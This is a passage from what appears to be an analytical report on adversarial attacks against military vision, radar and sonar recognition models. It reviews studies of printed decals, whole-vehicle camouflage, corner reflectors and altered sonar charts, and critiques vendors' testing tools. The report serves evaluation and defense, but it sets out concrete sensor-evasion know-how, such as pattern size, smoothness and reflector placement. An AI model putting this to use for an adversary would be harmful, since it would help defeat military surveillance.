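Smaller companies that work mainly on vision have documented tests much closer to what armed forces need. The British company Advai has gone furthest toward physical attacks. *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, published in April 2025 by DASA, the British government's defense innovation fund, describes how Advai and Dstl, the defense ministry's laboratory, developed printable patterns that disrupt vision systems. David Sully, Advai's chief executive, says that an automated drone might mistake a van for a tree or miss a vehicle altogether.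 Sully also says that Advai can compute the patterns with or without knowledge of the model's internals, and can make them resemble ordinary textures so that people don't notice them.

This is the right kind of attack in that an enemy could carry it out with a printer. But the account comes from a funder celebrating its investment, gives no success rates, distances or weather conditions, and describes research under contract. Advai's toolkit for customers appears in a catalogue of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. OECD's *Advai* describes stress tests for object detectors that cover both adversarial faults and natural ones such as camera noise, lighting and rotation, and a second OECD entry adds fog and skewed images. A buyer would have to ask whether the printable patterns come with the toolkit or remain with the government that paid for them. Advai (2024) also reports work with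 the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, on attacks against detectors, and admits that the known protections are only partial.

Bosch, the German engineering company, documents attacks on object detectors, which Mindgard's free test and Dreadnode's standard test lack. For Bosch AIShield's *Object Detection*, the customer provides a folder of images, a label file for each image and the model itself, which must belong to YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors. Because the tool has the model file, it doesn't depend on an endpoint that returns a single label. Bosch describes the feature as early access with limited functionality, and customers have to request it. A defense ministry would also have to be willing to hand over the model file.

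The mapping company NavInfo makes GuardAI for cars. NavInfo's *Build reliable and trustworthy models* lists tests for camera-specific distortions, difficult weather and adversarial attacks, and suggests using the product for vision tasks in other industries. A car's pedestrian detector and a drone's vehicle detector take similar input, so the software may well run on the drone's model. But simulated rain on a windshield camera may have little in common with what a drone's camera records from 3,000 meters.

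### Silence in the documentation

A vendor's software may be able to run a radar test that its documentation doesn't mention. Missing documentation is stronger evidence that there is no test when the vendor would be likely to advertise one. In an invented example, one vendor in five has a radar module. Because vendors like to advertise, only 30 percent of those with a module don't mention it, and none of those without a module claim to have one. A buyer who finds no mention should then lower the estimated chance that a vendor has a module from 20 percent to about 7 percent. If the customers are intelligence agencies that dislike publicity, perhaps 80 percent of vendors with a module wouldn't mention it, and the estimate drops only to about 17 percent. This is why missing documentation is fairly good evidence about a standard product but poor evidence about custom work for a defense ministry.

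As documented, Mindgard's 2026 command-line tool can't test an image classifier because it requires a text prompt in every request. HiddenLayer's attack-simulation page is an advertisement and was never meant to list every input format, so the product may still support formats the page doesn't mention. Customers can also use Dreadnode's software or Palo Alto Networks' adapters to add connections that the vendor never described, at their own expense.

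The industry as a whole faces no technical barrier to testing object detectors. Robust Intelligence documented tests for them in 2022, Bosch offers attacks on them now, and *Attack Types*, from the government-funded library HEART, lists attacks that make a detector overlook real objects or report ones that don't exist. A buyer can check what a product tests by asking for a run on the ministry's own model and keeping every input that the software sends. An engineer can then open those files to see whether they contain sentences, scattered pixels or something that an enemy could paint on a truck.

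## Physical-world evasion of camera-based detectors

In a digital image, a colorful square on a truck's roof can make a detector miss the truck. An enemy could print the square and glue it to a real roof, but the detector might still find the truck because the image doesn't include the effects of printing, sunlight, distance or the drone's movement. Since 2022, researchers have tested computed patterns on a full-size Jeep, on scale models and in simulated cities, with success rates from zero to 100 percent. Much of that spread comes from how each team set up its test.

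### What a pattern loses on the way to the camera

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured how much printing changes colors. They printed a chart of 216 colors, scanned it and compared the scan with the intended colors. The typical difference was 14.4 on a scale where a difference of about 1 is just noticeable, and the average colorfulness fell by 46 percent.

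This loss matters less than one might expect if the search for a pattern uses only colors the printer can reproduce. The study compared such a pattern with one made from a standard computer palette. The printable pattern was stronger against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. It was weaker against two of four detectors.

Distance costs the attacker more. The decal in this study is 2 meters wide and consists of 256 by 256 colored cells. At the working height that the authors assumed, each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimeters of ground. The number of cells that fall across one pixel is

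$$\rho = \frac{R\,g}{s} = \frac{256 \times 0.056}{2.0} \approx 7.2,$$

where $R$ is the number of cells across the decal, $g$ the width of ground that one pixel covers and $s$ the width of the decal. The camera blends each block of about seven by seven cells into a single color, so the decal arrives as a picture some 36 pixels wide. At twice the height it is 18 pixels wide. The attacker can't make up for this by covering the whole truck with one large decal, because a decal has to fit on a single flat panel. A sheet that spans the cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed is easy to paste into an image, but no one could stick it on.

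A flat roof also looks smaller from the side. At 60 degrees from the vertical, it looks half as deep as it does from directly above, and the doors and wheels, which carry no pattern, come into view. Movement also blurs the decal. A drone flying at 15 meters a second travels 25 centimeters during a 1/60-second exposure, which spreads each point of the decal over more than four of those pixels.

### Optimizing for one picture or for many

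A pixel-budget attack ignores all of this. In the notation used earlier, it solves this problem for one stored picture $x$:

$$\max_{\lVert d \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(f(x+d),\, y),$$

with $\varepsilon$ as the cap on each pixel's change. A physical attacker doesn't know which picture the camera will take. Expectation over transformation, the technique mentioned earlier for this problem, looks for one change $u$ to the scene that raises the loss on average:

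$$\max_{u \in U} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,g)\sim D}\big[\,L(f(g(s+u)),\, y)\,\big].$$

As before, $s$ is the scene, $g$ is the effect of the sensor and the signal processing, and $U$ is the set of changes an enemy could make to the scene. $D$ is the mix of scenes and viewing conditions that the attacker expects, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that mix.

No computer can work out this average exactly, so the software estimates it by sampling. At each step, it picks a random condition, such as a pickup seen from 40 meters in morning light, simulates how the current pattern would look, and adjusts the pattern slightly to raise the loss. After thousands of steps, the pattern is a compromise between all the conditions.

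Shrestha and colleagues compared a single shared decal with decals computed separately for each of 24 simulated overhead views of vehicles. Even under the printing constraints, every separate decal fooled the segmentation model on its own view. A single decal for all vehicles and heights fooled the same model in only 41.7 percent of those views. The separate decals also removed 26.2 percent of the vehicle's uncovered pixels from the model's segmentation, compared with 3.0 percent for the shared decal. The image tests that Mindgard and Dreadnode document compute a new change for every picture, so their success rates correspond to the result for separate decals, which the study calls an upper bound and not an attack.

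Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-PGA* that a search for the pattern with the best average success rate can select one that fails badly in a few conditions. The table illustrates this with invented success rates, in percent.

| Pattern | Low, overhead | High, overhead | Low, from the side | High, from the side | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to one view | 100 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
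| Best on average | 85 | 65 | 60 | 10 | 55 | 10 |
| Best in the worst case | 50 | 45 | 45 | 40 | 45 | 40 |

A tester using expectation over transformation would choose the second pattern. Lou and colleagues instead concentrate the search on the conditions in which the current pattern does worst, which favors the third. An enemy who knows that the drone always follows the same road at the same height might reasonably prefer the second pattern, but a circling drone will soon reach the angle at which that pattern fails. Reporting only the 55 percent hides this difference, so physical tests should give a rate for each condition.

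The choice of $D$ also matters. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, computed clothing patterns to hide a person from a drone's detector. The pattern succeeded in 93.02 percent of cases when the search rendered people at several sizes, and in 58.96 percent when it did not. Both figures come from rendered images, although the team also printed the clothes and used a drone to film someone wearing them. The search covered cameras between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal, so the results apply to a drone that views people from the side and may not hold for one overhead.

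### The desert test of 2022

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran one of the few tests with a full-size vehicle, described in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. The team, from RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, computed patches to attack four versions of Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector. In the main experiments, they printed patches 4 feet square and put them on the roof of a Jeep Wrangler or on the ground along its route. They drove the Jeep around a property in the Mojave Desert while a drone filmed it in 22 sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 meters).

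The patches worked very well on stored images. Average precision scores a detector from 0 to 100 on how well it finds every object without false alarms. For the version trained on low-altitude drone photographs, the larger patch cut the score from 71 to 2, while a patch of random pixels of the same size left it at 71. But in the desert footage, the team found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

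The patches still worked when the team pasted them into the desert images digitally, and they partly worked when someone photographed the prints up close with a phone. The team concluded that size was the most likely problem. In one stored image, shrinking the patch to 89.5 percent of its size removed its effect. The mismatch was much bigger for the patches computed on satellite pictures, because 160 pixels at 30 centimeters each correspond to a square 48 meters wide, and the print was 40 times smaller.

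Assuming an ordinary wide-angle drone lens, the patch was probably only about a dozen pixels wide in the video, compared with 160 or 320 pixels in the files. Expectation over transformation is meant to make a pattern robust to such changes, but the team used it for only one patch, with sizes from half to double the original. The technique made no noticeable difference, which isn't surprising if the patch really shrank more than tenfold.

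The test is therefore weak evidence about what a well-prepared attacker could do. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one attack method and trained each detector for no more than eight hours on a single graphics processor. They also chose an attack that fills the patch with false detections and distracts the detector from nearby objects, which is an odd choice for hiding the vehicle carrying the patch. The test is much stronger evidence that results on stored images can fail to predict results outdoors. A tool that attacked the same detectors on stored images would have reported that they failed almost completely, but the attack had no effect outdoors.

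### Printed decals seen from above

Shrestha and colleagues avoided several of these problems in their September 2026 study. They built the limits on color, panel size and resolution into the search, and averaged over views of seven vehicles in a simulated city. They tested the result on three other vehicles in 2,534 simulated views, from heights of 19 to 63 meters. They also compared each computed decal with an ordinary printed design of the same size in the same place, which few studies do.

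Across the four detectors, the computed decals caused a miss in 2.9 to 6.8 percent of cases, compared with 1.1 to 4.9 percent for the ordinary design. The computed pattern itself added at most 2.6 percentage points. If a product reported a 5 percent success rate here, that rate would mostly be due to having something on the roof.

The segmentation models were more vulnerable, and against one of them the computed pattern added 59.6 points. The scoring may partly explain this. The study counts a segmentation model as fooled when the region it marks overlaps too little with the vehicle's true outline, so a decal can succeed by removing the part of the roof it covers from that region. On the model the study examined most closely, the decal removed 11.1 percent of the vehicle's pixels underneath it and only 1.9 percent elsewhere.

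For that model, the success rate fell from 28.9 percent within 10 degrees of the vertical to 7.4 percent between 30 and 40 degrees, and to zero beyond 60 degrees. In views from nearly overhead, it dropped from 69.1 percent below 30 meters to 18.2 percent between 30 and 40 meters, and to 3.6 percent above 50 meters. Time of day mattered less, with rates between 10.8 and 17.4 percent.

These rates make it hard to hide a truck from a passing drone. A drone flying at 15 meters a second at a height of 50 meters takes almost six seconds to get from 60 degrees off the vertical to directly overhead, and it records about 170 frames on the way. The decal worked in fewer than 1 percent of views between 50 and 60 degrees, so the model would almost certainly have detected the truck before the drone was overhead. The earlier worry that the same patch in the same light gives the same error in every frame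 applies mainly to a hovering drone, because a passing drone's viewing angle keeps changing.

The physical part of the study used two die-cast model cars. The authors photographed each one with and without the printed decal, at distances chosen so that the model filled as much of the image as a real vehicle would from the air. In 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, the detector found the car every time, with or without the decal. Zero successes don't prove a success rate of zero. The usual upper limit at 95 percent confidence for no successes in $n$ trials is

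$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which gives 13.3 percent for 21 trials. The detector in these photographs was RetinaNet, which the decal had fooled in about 5 percent of simulated views. At a true rate of 5 percent, a run of 21 failures would happen about one time in three, so the experiment was too small to show whether the decal works worse in reality than in simulation.

The upper limit may also be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If results from the same position tend to match, there were effectively only seven trials, and the limit rises to about 35 percent. The decal succeeded once, in one of the closest photographs, but the calculation excludes that photograph because its equivalent height fell below the simulated range. According to the paper, the limit applies to the model cars tested and should not be cited for full-size vehicles outdoors.

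### Camouflage over the whole vehicle

An attacker who covers the entire car doesn't need the camera to see the roof. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a covering, computed for a simulated Audi with cameras 5 to 15 meters away. It cut the average precision of YOLOv3, the detector used to compute it, from 90.17 to 2.16. On five other detectors, the score fell to between 6 and 29. An older camouflage design, tested the same way, only brought YOLOv3 down to 86.81, so an unusual paint job alone isn't enough.

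The camouflage worked least well from ground level, where the tires were still visible to the detector. The team then printed the pattern on 1:24 scale models, and it worked less well than in simulation. The detector's score fell as the camera moved away, but Liang and colleagues attributed this mainly to the detector, which is worse at recognizing distant cars anyway. Without an unpainted car at the same distance for comparison, a tester would have attributed the drop to the paint.

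Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, report the best results so far on a physical object under varied conditions. They computed one camouflage against four detectors, printed it on film and wrapped it around a 1:18 factory model of a car. They photographed the model from various angles and distances and counted a success whenever the detector's confidence fell below 50 percent. The camouflage succeeded in 65.71 percent of cases against those four detectors. It did slightly better against other detectors, succeeding in 72.76 percent of cases with conventional convolutional networks and 70.63 percent with transformers, a newer design.

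The high rates on unfamiliar detectors matter because an enemy seldom has a copy of the model on the drone. However, these detectors were all public, and a military model trained on its own sensor's images may have different weaknesses.

Liu and colleagues also explain why many patterns that work on digital images fail on physical objects. Pixel attacks tend to produce fine, disordered noise, which a real camera blurs away as the distance and angle change. The team's search for patterns therefore penalizes sharp jumps between neighboring points, which produces broad, smooth shapes. Without that penalty, the attack's success rate against the convolutional networks fell from 82 to 68 percent in simulation.

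Success rates on the scale model were 9 to 11 points lower than the 77, 82 and 80 percent that the simulation had predicted for the three groups, but the groups ranked in the same order. A buyer would want this kind of prediction from an attack-simulation product. The evidence covers only three groups of detectors and one model car, but it suggests that rendering the whole vehicle under many conditions could provide information that editing stored pixels does not.

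Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, report a 100 percent success rate, but in a much easier test. The team, which includes researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory, used an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs so that they match their surroundings and fool a detector. For the physical test, they photographed small 3D-printed scenes and cars, computed a camouflage for each photograph and projected it back onto the same object in a nearly dark room. They then photographed each object again, and all 15 of these second photographs counted as successes.

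Each camouflage had to work only from the position for which the team had computed it, so the result is comparable to the 24 separate decals of Shrestha and colleagues, which also worked every time. The high detection thresholds also made evasion easier. The team counted an aerial vehicle as detected only if the confidence exceeded 0.948, and a vehicle seen from the ground only above 0.806, because the detector had performed best on ordinary images at those thresholds. In one group the scores stayed below 0.71, so some of those vehicles might have counted as detected under the 50 percent threshold of Liu and colleagues. Even with the team's own thresholds, 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true rate as low as 82 percent. Fang and colleagues note that their method doesn't model three-dimensional shape, materials or changes of viewpoint.

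| Study | Physical test | Camera distance | Result on images or in simulation | Result on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartnett and colleagues | Full-size Jeep filmed by drone | About 120 m | Average precision from 71 to 2 for one detector | No frame with the intended effect |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Two die-cast models | Equivalent to 21–49 m | At most 2.6 points above an ordinary decal on detectors | 0 of 21 |
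| Liang and colleagues | 1:24 models | 5–15 m in simulation | Average precision from 90 to 2 | Weaker than in simulation |
| Liu and colleagues | 1:18 model | 5–40 m in simulation | 77–82 percent success | 66–73 percent success |
| Fang and colleagues | Projection onto 3D-printed models | One fixed view each | Average precision from 98 to 18 for one detector | 15 of 15 |

The successful tests covered the whole vehicle, while the unsuccessful ones used a patch that appeared in the camera image as a few dozen pixels or fewer. This fits the calculation of how much detail survives, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove that lost detail explains the results.

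Scale models reproduce the geometry of real vehicles reasonably well. A 1:18 model car 2 meters from a camera appears the same size as a real car 36 meters away. But as Shrestha and colleagues note, the models don't reproduce the surface finish of a full-size vehicle, the air between it and the camera, or the motion of the aircraft. The Jeep in the Mojave also drove through bright glare and clouds of loose dirt, and trees partly hid it.

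### Infrared cameras

All of these experiments used visible-light cameras, and their success rates don't apply to infrared. Military drones often also carry a thermal camera, which records the heat that surfaces radiate. Black and white squares of ordinary paint look almost the same in its images when they are at the same temperature. In sunlight the black square warms up more and stands out, but the difference fades after dark. A printed pattern that depends on color contrast may therefore not appear in the thermal image, while the warm engine cover and exhaust remain visible.

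To fool a thermal model, an attacker has to make parts of the vehicle look warmer or cooler. Fine patterns blur as heat spreads through the metal, and thermal cameras usually have fewer pixels than visible-light cameras. If each thermal pixel covers ground twice as wide as a visible-light pixel does, the 2-meter decal described above spans 18 pixels instead of 36.

Many night cameras light the scene with a near-infrared lamp and record the reflection. Printed patterns can show up in these images, but two inks that look very different in daylight may reflect near-infrared light equally well, in which case the pattern disappears.

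In the formula for expectation over transformation, $g$ would have to describe a thermal camera, and $U$ would have to describe the changes in apparent temperature that someone could bring about. A product that treats the thermal image as a grayscale photograph does neither. It has the same problem as with the sonar spectrogram, because the edited pixels may correspond to temperatures that no part of a truck could have.

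A force that uses both kinds of camera makes the attacker's work harder still. Suppose a pattern hides a truck from the visible-light model 70 percent of the time and from the thermal model 10 percent of the time. If the two models fail independently, the pattern hides the truck from both only 7 percent of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

### Computed patterns or ordinary concealment

Hartnett and colleagues concluded more broadly from their failure in the desert that a computed pattern is a serious threat only if it works at least as well as the simpler methods available to the same enemy. Someone trying to defeat a stop-sign detector could design an adversarial sticker, but could also put a bag over the sign. Armies already have nets, paint and decoys and know how to use them, whereas a patch requires someone to choose its size, resolution, paper and position, and to have some access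 to the model or its training data. Hartnett and colleagues judged that such patches were not an immediate threat to overhead detectors.

The paper acknowledges a gap in its argument. It did not test a net or a coat of plain camouflage paint, so its comparison has results for only one side.

Fang and colleagues offer a partial comparison between ordinary camouflage and paint designed to fool a detector. In one experiment, they repainted vehicles only to match their surroundings, roughly as ordinary camouflage does. This lowered one detector's average precision on aerial photographs from 98.3 to 92.4. When they also designed the paint to fool the detector, the score fell to 18.3. With another detector and another way of choosing the colors, matching the surroundings alone lowered the score from 97.8 to 52.9, and also targeting the detector lowered it to 11.1. Ordinary paint can therefore reduce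 detector performance considerably, but paint designed to fool the detector was clearly more effective in every pairing.

These are edited photographs, however. Unlike paint, a net breaks up the vehicle's outline and can cover the wheels, which let the detector find the simulated Audi at ground level. But a truck can't drive far under a draped net, as it can with paint. Analysts also watch some of the same video as the software, and a garish computed pattern that hides a truck from the detector may attract their attention. Fang and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both try to avoid this by matching natural or military colors, which somewhat limits the patterns their search can consider.

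The newer results also weaken the point about access. Liu and colleagues' camouflage fooled detectors that were not used in the search, so an enemy might need only public models. The desert test is also not the only one with real cars. In their review of earlier work, Shrestha and colleagues report that Du and colleagues put patches on and around cars and found that the attack carried over to an overhead detector. The same review cites Woo and Lee, who found a large gap between digital and physical results for vehicles seen from the air.

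RAND's skepticism still looks right for a small patch seen from high above. For full camouflage filmed from a few tens of meters, it is no longer safe to assume the attack will fail, though none of these studies has shown it working on a full-size vehicle. A fairly simple experiment could settle much of the argument by filming the same truck on the same day with computed camouflage, with a standard net, and with neither.

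Mindgard's documentation claims that perturbations computed offline transfer to the real world. Some do, but those that worked under varied conditions came from searches that simulated many views and favored smooth shapes, unlike the two image attacks that Mindgard describes. The Mojave patches show how completely a pattern can fail without these steps. Mindgard's example of stickers on a drone is also a hard case, because at 5.6 centimeters per pixel, a 20-centimeter sticker is less than four pixels wide. A camera with a long lens would record the sticker in more detail, so the claim may hold at some distances, and a buyer should ask at which distances anyone has tested it.

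## Evasion of radar, sonar and radio-signal models

A camera records a printed pattern roughly as it looks. Radar, sonar and radio receivers record waves, and software computes the model's input from them, so it is harder to find an object, sound or transmission that produces a given input.

### What a radar model receives

SAR measures the strength of each echo and its phase, which is the point the wave has reached in its cycle. Each pixel adds up the echoes from one small patch of ground. If the patch contains reflecting points with strengths $a_k$ and phases $\varphi_k$, the pixel's value is the complex number

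$$z = \sum_k a_k e^{i\varphi_k}.$$

Most recognition models receive only its size, $|z|$, as a brightness.

Two equal radar echoes combine to twice the amplitude of one when they are in step, and cancel when they are half a cycle apart. Most of the vehicle studies below use MSTAR, a collection of radar images that the US military recorded in the 1990s at a wavelength of 3.1 centimeters. Because the wave travels out and back, moving a reflector 8 millimeters toward such a radar shifts its echo by half a cycle, which can turn a bright pixel dark. On grass or gravel, the echoes from many small reflectors add up at random and give the image a grain called speckle.

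A range profile is a line of numbers giving the strength of the echo from each distance. Echoes from the same distance are combined into one number, so the echo of a reflector beside a tank can merge with the echo of the turret. Goodwin (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, considered training radar models on complex echoes altered before being processed into an image.

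An image-attack library alters the finished image, which no longer contains phase information. It can brighten a single pixel, which no reflector can do. It can darken a pixel just as easily, whereas an enemy would need absorbing material or a second echo exactly out of phase with the first.

The tool also treats equal steps in pixel brightness as equal changes, even when they represent very different amounts of radar power. Suppose it stores the radar image as an ordinary picture in which 255 steps cover 60 decibels, a factor of one million in power. A cap of 8 steps then lets the power of every pixel rise by up to 54 percent. On a bright edge of the hull, that rise adds 100,000 times as much power as it does on a shadow pixel 50 decibels darker. The two changes would require very different reflectors.

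*SRAW-Attack* (2026) points out that SAR images also differ from photographs in containing little information outside a few bright points, so effective attacks often need changes that a person can see. To avoid this, it bends the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. That may hide the change in a file, but it is hard to think of anything an army could do to a tank that would bend its radar image in the same way. Hiding the change may also matter less than it does with photographs, because people find SAR images hard to read and are likely to rely on software, as Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAIPAS*.

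### Attacks built from reflectors

The usual physical tool is the corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that reflect radar waves back to their source. It is cheap, needs no power and appears as a bright spot on radar.

*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) replaced free pixel changes with such spots. Its attack uses a standard scattering model, which describes how a simple reflecting part appears in a SAR image. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, give the seven numbers that define each part: its strength, two coordinates, length, orientation, and how the echo varies with frequency and viewing angle. If $I(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N)$ is the image of $N$ such parts, the search becomes

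$$\max_{\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N} \; L\big(f(x + I(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N)),\, y\big).$$

With three parts the attacker chooses 21 numbers. A pixel attack on the same 88-by-88-pixel image chooses 7,744.

The formula alone doesn't make an attack realistic. The 2022 attack began its search on the vehicle and in its radar shadow, because that area carries most of the information about the vehicle's shape. Ye and colleagues at the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory objected that a reflector in the shadow would hardly show, since little of the radar's signal gets there. They added a term to the search that pulls each reflector onto the vehicle.

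Ye and colleagues' method succeeded more often than the older one in simulated attacks on 100 MSTAR images and nine classifiers. But before scoring, they removed every reflector that lay off the vehicle, which could leave the older method with fewer reflectors or none. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much the older attack depended on placing reflectors in impossible positions than of which search is stronger.

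Both attacks assume the enemy knows the direction the radar will look from. Lemeire and colleagues drop this assumption. They simulate how a wave bounces among the three plates of each reflector, which is 30 centimeters across, pass the echo through the radar's image-forming steps, and add the result to a real MSTAR image. A genetic algorithm then adjusts the reflectors' positions and angles, 13 numbers for a set of four, to raise the average loss of AConvNet, a classifier designed for SAR, over views spaced about 10 degrees apart. The fooling rate is the share of correctly recognized images that the model gets wrong after the attack.

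| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the viewing angle | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4, placed at random | Nothing | 7.4% |
| 3, optimized | Nothing | 40.7% |
| 4, optimized | Nothing | 69.1% |
| 8, optimized | Nothing | 82.2% |
| 1, optimized | Within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| 1, optimized | Exactly | Up to 99.2% |

The random placement is a control, like the ordinary printed decal in Shrestha and colleagues' camera study. Extra bright spots alone account for very little of the 69.1 percent. The last row is comparable to the decals computed separately for single views, and an attack on a single stored image also belongs in that row. If a product reported 99 percent from such a test, the result would apply to an enemy who knows exactly where the radar will be. When the search used views 90 degrees apart, the rate for four reflectors fell to 37.0 percent.

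These rates may matter more in practice than per-frame rates do for drone video at thirty frames a second. A radar satellite may deliver only one image of a vehicle per pass, so a wrong label can last until the next pass. If the results of two passes from different directions were independent, the chance of fooling the classifier both times would be about 48 percent.

The test has several limitations. For each vehicle type, the MSTAR images used in the attack all show the same physical scene, so the result covers one howitzer or one tank on one piece of ground. The files don't record absolute brightness, so the team had to choose a brightness for the reflectors. They used half the average peak brightness of the vehicles, and another choice could raise or lower the fooling rate. The simulation also leaves out echoes that bounce between the hull and a reflector, and it doesn't account for the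 hull hiding a reflector from the radar. Some of the computed positions might block a hatch or a sight.

An enemy may also lack the model and its training images. Reflectors that Lemeire and colleagues computed against AConvNet fooled AlexNet, a general image classifier, 76.9 percent of the time, but attacks computed on other models generally transferred less well. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) studies a harder case, in which the attacker has only simulated radar images and the target model was trained on measured ones. With three added scatterers, the attacks succeeded 26.25 percent of the time on average, and a method for improving transfer raised this to 35.25 percent. For an enemy without access to the other side's data, these figures are probably a better guide than 99 percent.

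An attacker can also change the vehicle's surface instead of adding reflectors. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) alters how strongly each surface of a three-dimensional model reflects and scatters radar waves, then computes the image with RaySAR, a radar simulator. It reports an improvement of more than 30 percent over digital attacks against convolutional networks. This is surprising because a digital attack without limits could copy any physical one pixel by pixel. The advantage must come from limits on the digital attacks or from a weaker search method in those attacks. RaySAR needs data on how materials reflect radar, which Lemeire and colleagues describe as scarce.

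### Radar detectors and real radar hardware

*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) describes an attack on detectors that search for ships, whereas the attacks above target classifiers. The attack subtracts a computed pattern from the bright pixels of each ship. On 100 images, it reduced the average precision of a YOLOv5 detector from 97.9 to 37.2. The share of missed ships rose from 4 to 41 percent, and false alarms rose from about one in 23 images to about one per image.

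Zhang and colleagues report that their pattern did far more damage than three older kinds of patch. But they placed the older patches at random and put their own directly on the ships. They also didn't compare it with dimming each ship by the same amount, so it isn't clear how much of the effect comes from the pattern.

Zhang and colleagues call the attack physically realizable, but so far they have carried it out only in image files. To do it at sea, they envisage using a transmitter whose signal cancels part of the ship's echo. The timing would have to be extremely precise. At a wavelength of 3.1 centimeters, a canceling signal of the right strength still leaves half the echo's amplitude if its path length is off by 2.5 millimeters, and an error of half a wavelength doubles the amplitude.

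Of these studies, *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (Dorje, Madden and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to real radar hardware, though at a much shorter range. The team studied the kind of scanner that airports use for passengers. One small radar moved across 31,250 positions about 23 centimeters from an object, while a second radar transmitted toward it. The team recorded the waveform with and without the second radar and took the difference as the attack signal. They simulated the rest because cheap radars can't synchronize closely enough for a live attack.

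Dorje and colleagues attacked the software that forms the image, with no recognition model involved. The attack made objects vanish or turn into other objects. Hiding an object from classical imaging software took an average of 0.23 times the scanner's own signal power. Hiding one from software based on neural networks took 4.6 times the scanner's power, and capping the attacker at one tenth of the scanner's power largely protected that software. However, three of the five neural networks worked only on simulated data, so the comparison between the two kinds of software was not on equal terms.

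There is some evidence that physical objects can fool car radar. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, a 2025 survey, lists a 3-centimeter-square tag of stainless steel foil that hides a target from a vehicle's radar. It also warns that one attack with specially designed objects has worked in the laboratory but remains unverified in changing real-world conditions. Car radar works over short distances, and its output looks nothing like a SAR image of a tank. According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody had physically demonstrated an attack on SAR by late 2026.

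### Sonar that listens

Active sonar, unlike passive sonar, sends out a sound and records the echo (*Design and Performance Evaluation of a Deep Neural Network for Spectrum Recognition*). The two types give an attacker different opportunities.

Two kinds of chart are common in passive sonar. LOFAR shows the steady tones of machinery, and DEMON shows the rhythm that a propeller imposes on the surrounding noise. A four-bladed propeller turning 120 times a minute produces a line at 8 hertz, with weaker lines at 16 and 24. If the captain slows to 90 turns, the lines move together to 6, 12 and 18. Slowing down is about the easiest evasion there is, but a pixel attack with a small budget can't represent it because every line moves to a different place on the chart. The pixel attack can also shift one line and leave the others alone, which no captain can do.

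A ship can also add sound. Let $s(t)$ be its own noise and $u(t)$ the added sound. Both reach the underwater microphone directly and by bouncing off the surface and the seabed. If path $k$ weakens the sound by a factor $b_k$ and delays it by $\tau_k$, the recording is

$$r(t) = \sum_k b_k\,\big[s(t-\tau_k) + u(t-\tau_k)\big] + n(t),$$

where $n$ is the noise of the sea. An added sound that starts 10 decibels below the ship's noise at a given frequency is still about 10 decibels below it five kilometers away, because both have taken the same paths. The attacker doesn't have to know the distance to get the balance right. But the overlapping delays blur any finely timed pattern, and eventually the sea drowns the weaker sound.

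Canceling sound works only in some directions. A 300-hertz engine hum has a wavelength of about 5 meters in water. Suppose a loudspeaker 2.5 meters forward of the engine plays an inverted copy of the hum to cancel it. A listener directly to the side hears almost nothing, but a listener straight ahead hears the hum at twice its original amplitude.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), from China's National University of Defense Technology, describe the attack in their paper *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* as the first in this field. They attacked four models with two existing methods, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, using two sets of real ship recordings with 433 and 3,000 test samples. With the stronger perturbations, projected gradient descent cut overall accuracy by about 70 percent on both sets.

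Feng and colleagues changed the chart, though, rather than the sound in the water. Their Mel spectrogram worsens the problem described earlier for sonar charts because it also merges neighboring frequencies into bands. Changing how the software prepares or rescales the charts appeared to improve resistance, which gives defenders a practical hint. Otherwise, the study shows what an intruder on the ship's network could do, but little about what a submarine could do.

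Scarce data make a model's accuracy uncertain even before an attack. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) found that popular datasets often put recordings of the same ship in both training and test data, so a model can score well by memorizing individual ships. On one dataset, accuracy was 89 percent with shared ships and 42 percent without them. The team's own dataset has 4,218 ships, and the best model was 66.5 percent accurate on a balanced version with five classes. If an attack-simulation product reported only the accuracy after an attack, readers could attribute to the attack errors that the model makes anyway.

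The same leak can distort an attack result. Feng and colleagues' larger dataset has DeepShip's four ship classes, and DeepShip is one of the collections in which Hashemi and colleagues found the leak when researchers split the files at random. If Feng's test data shared ships with the training data, the attack may have disrupted the model's recognition of particular ships and not its general ability to recognize a class such as tankers. Adding ships would do more to fix this than adding recording hours. Doubling the number of ships raised accuracy by about 2.5 points, compared with about one point for doubling the hours.

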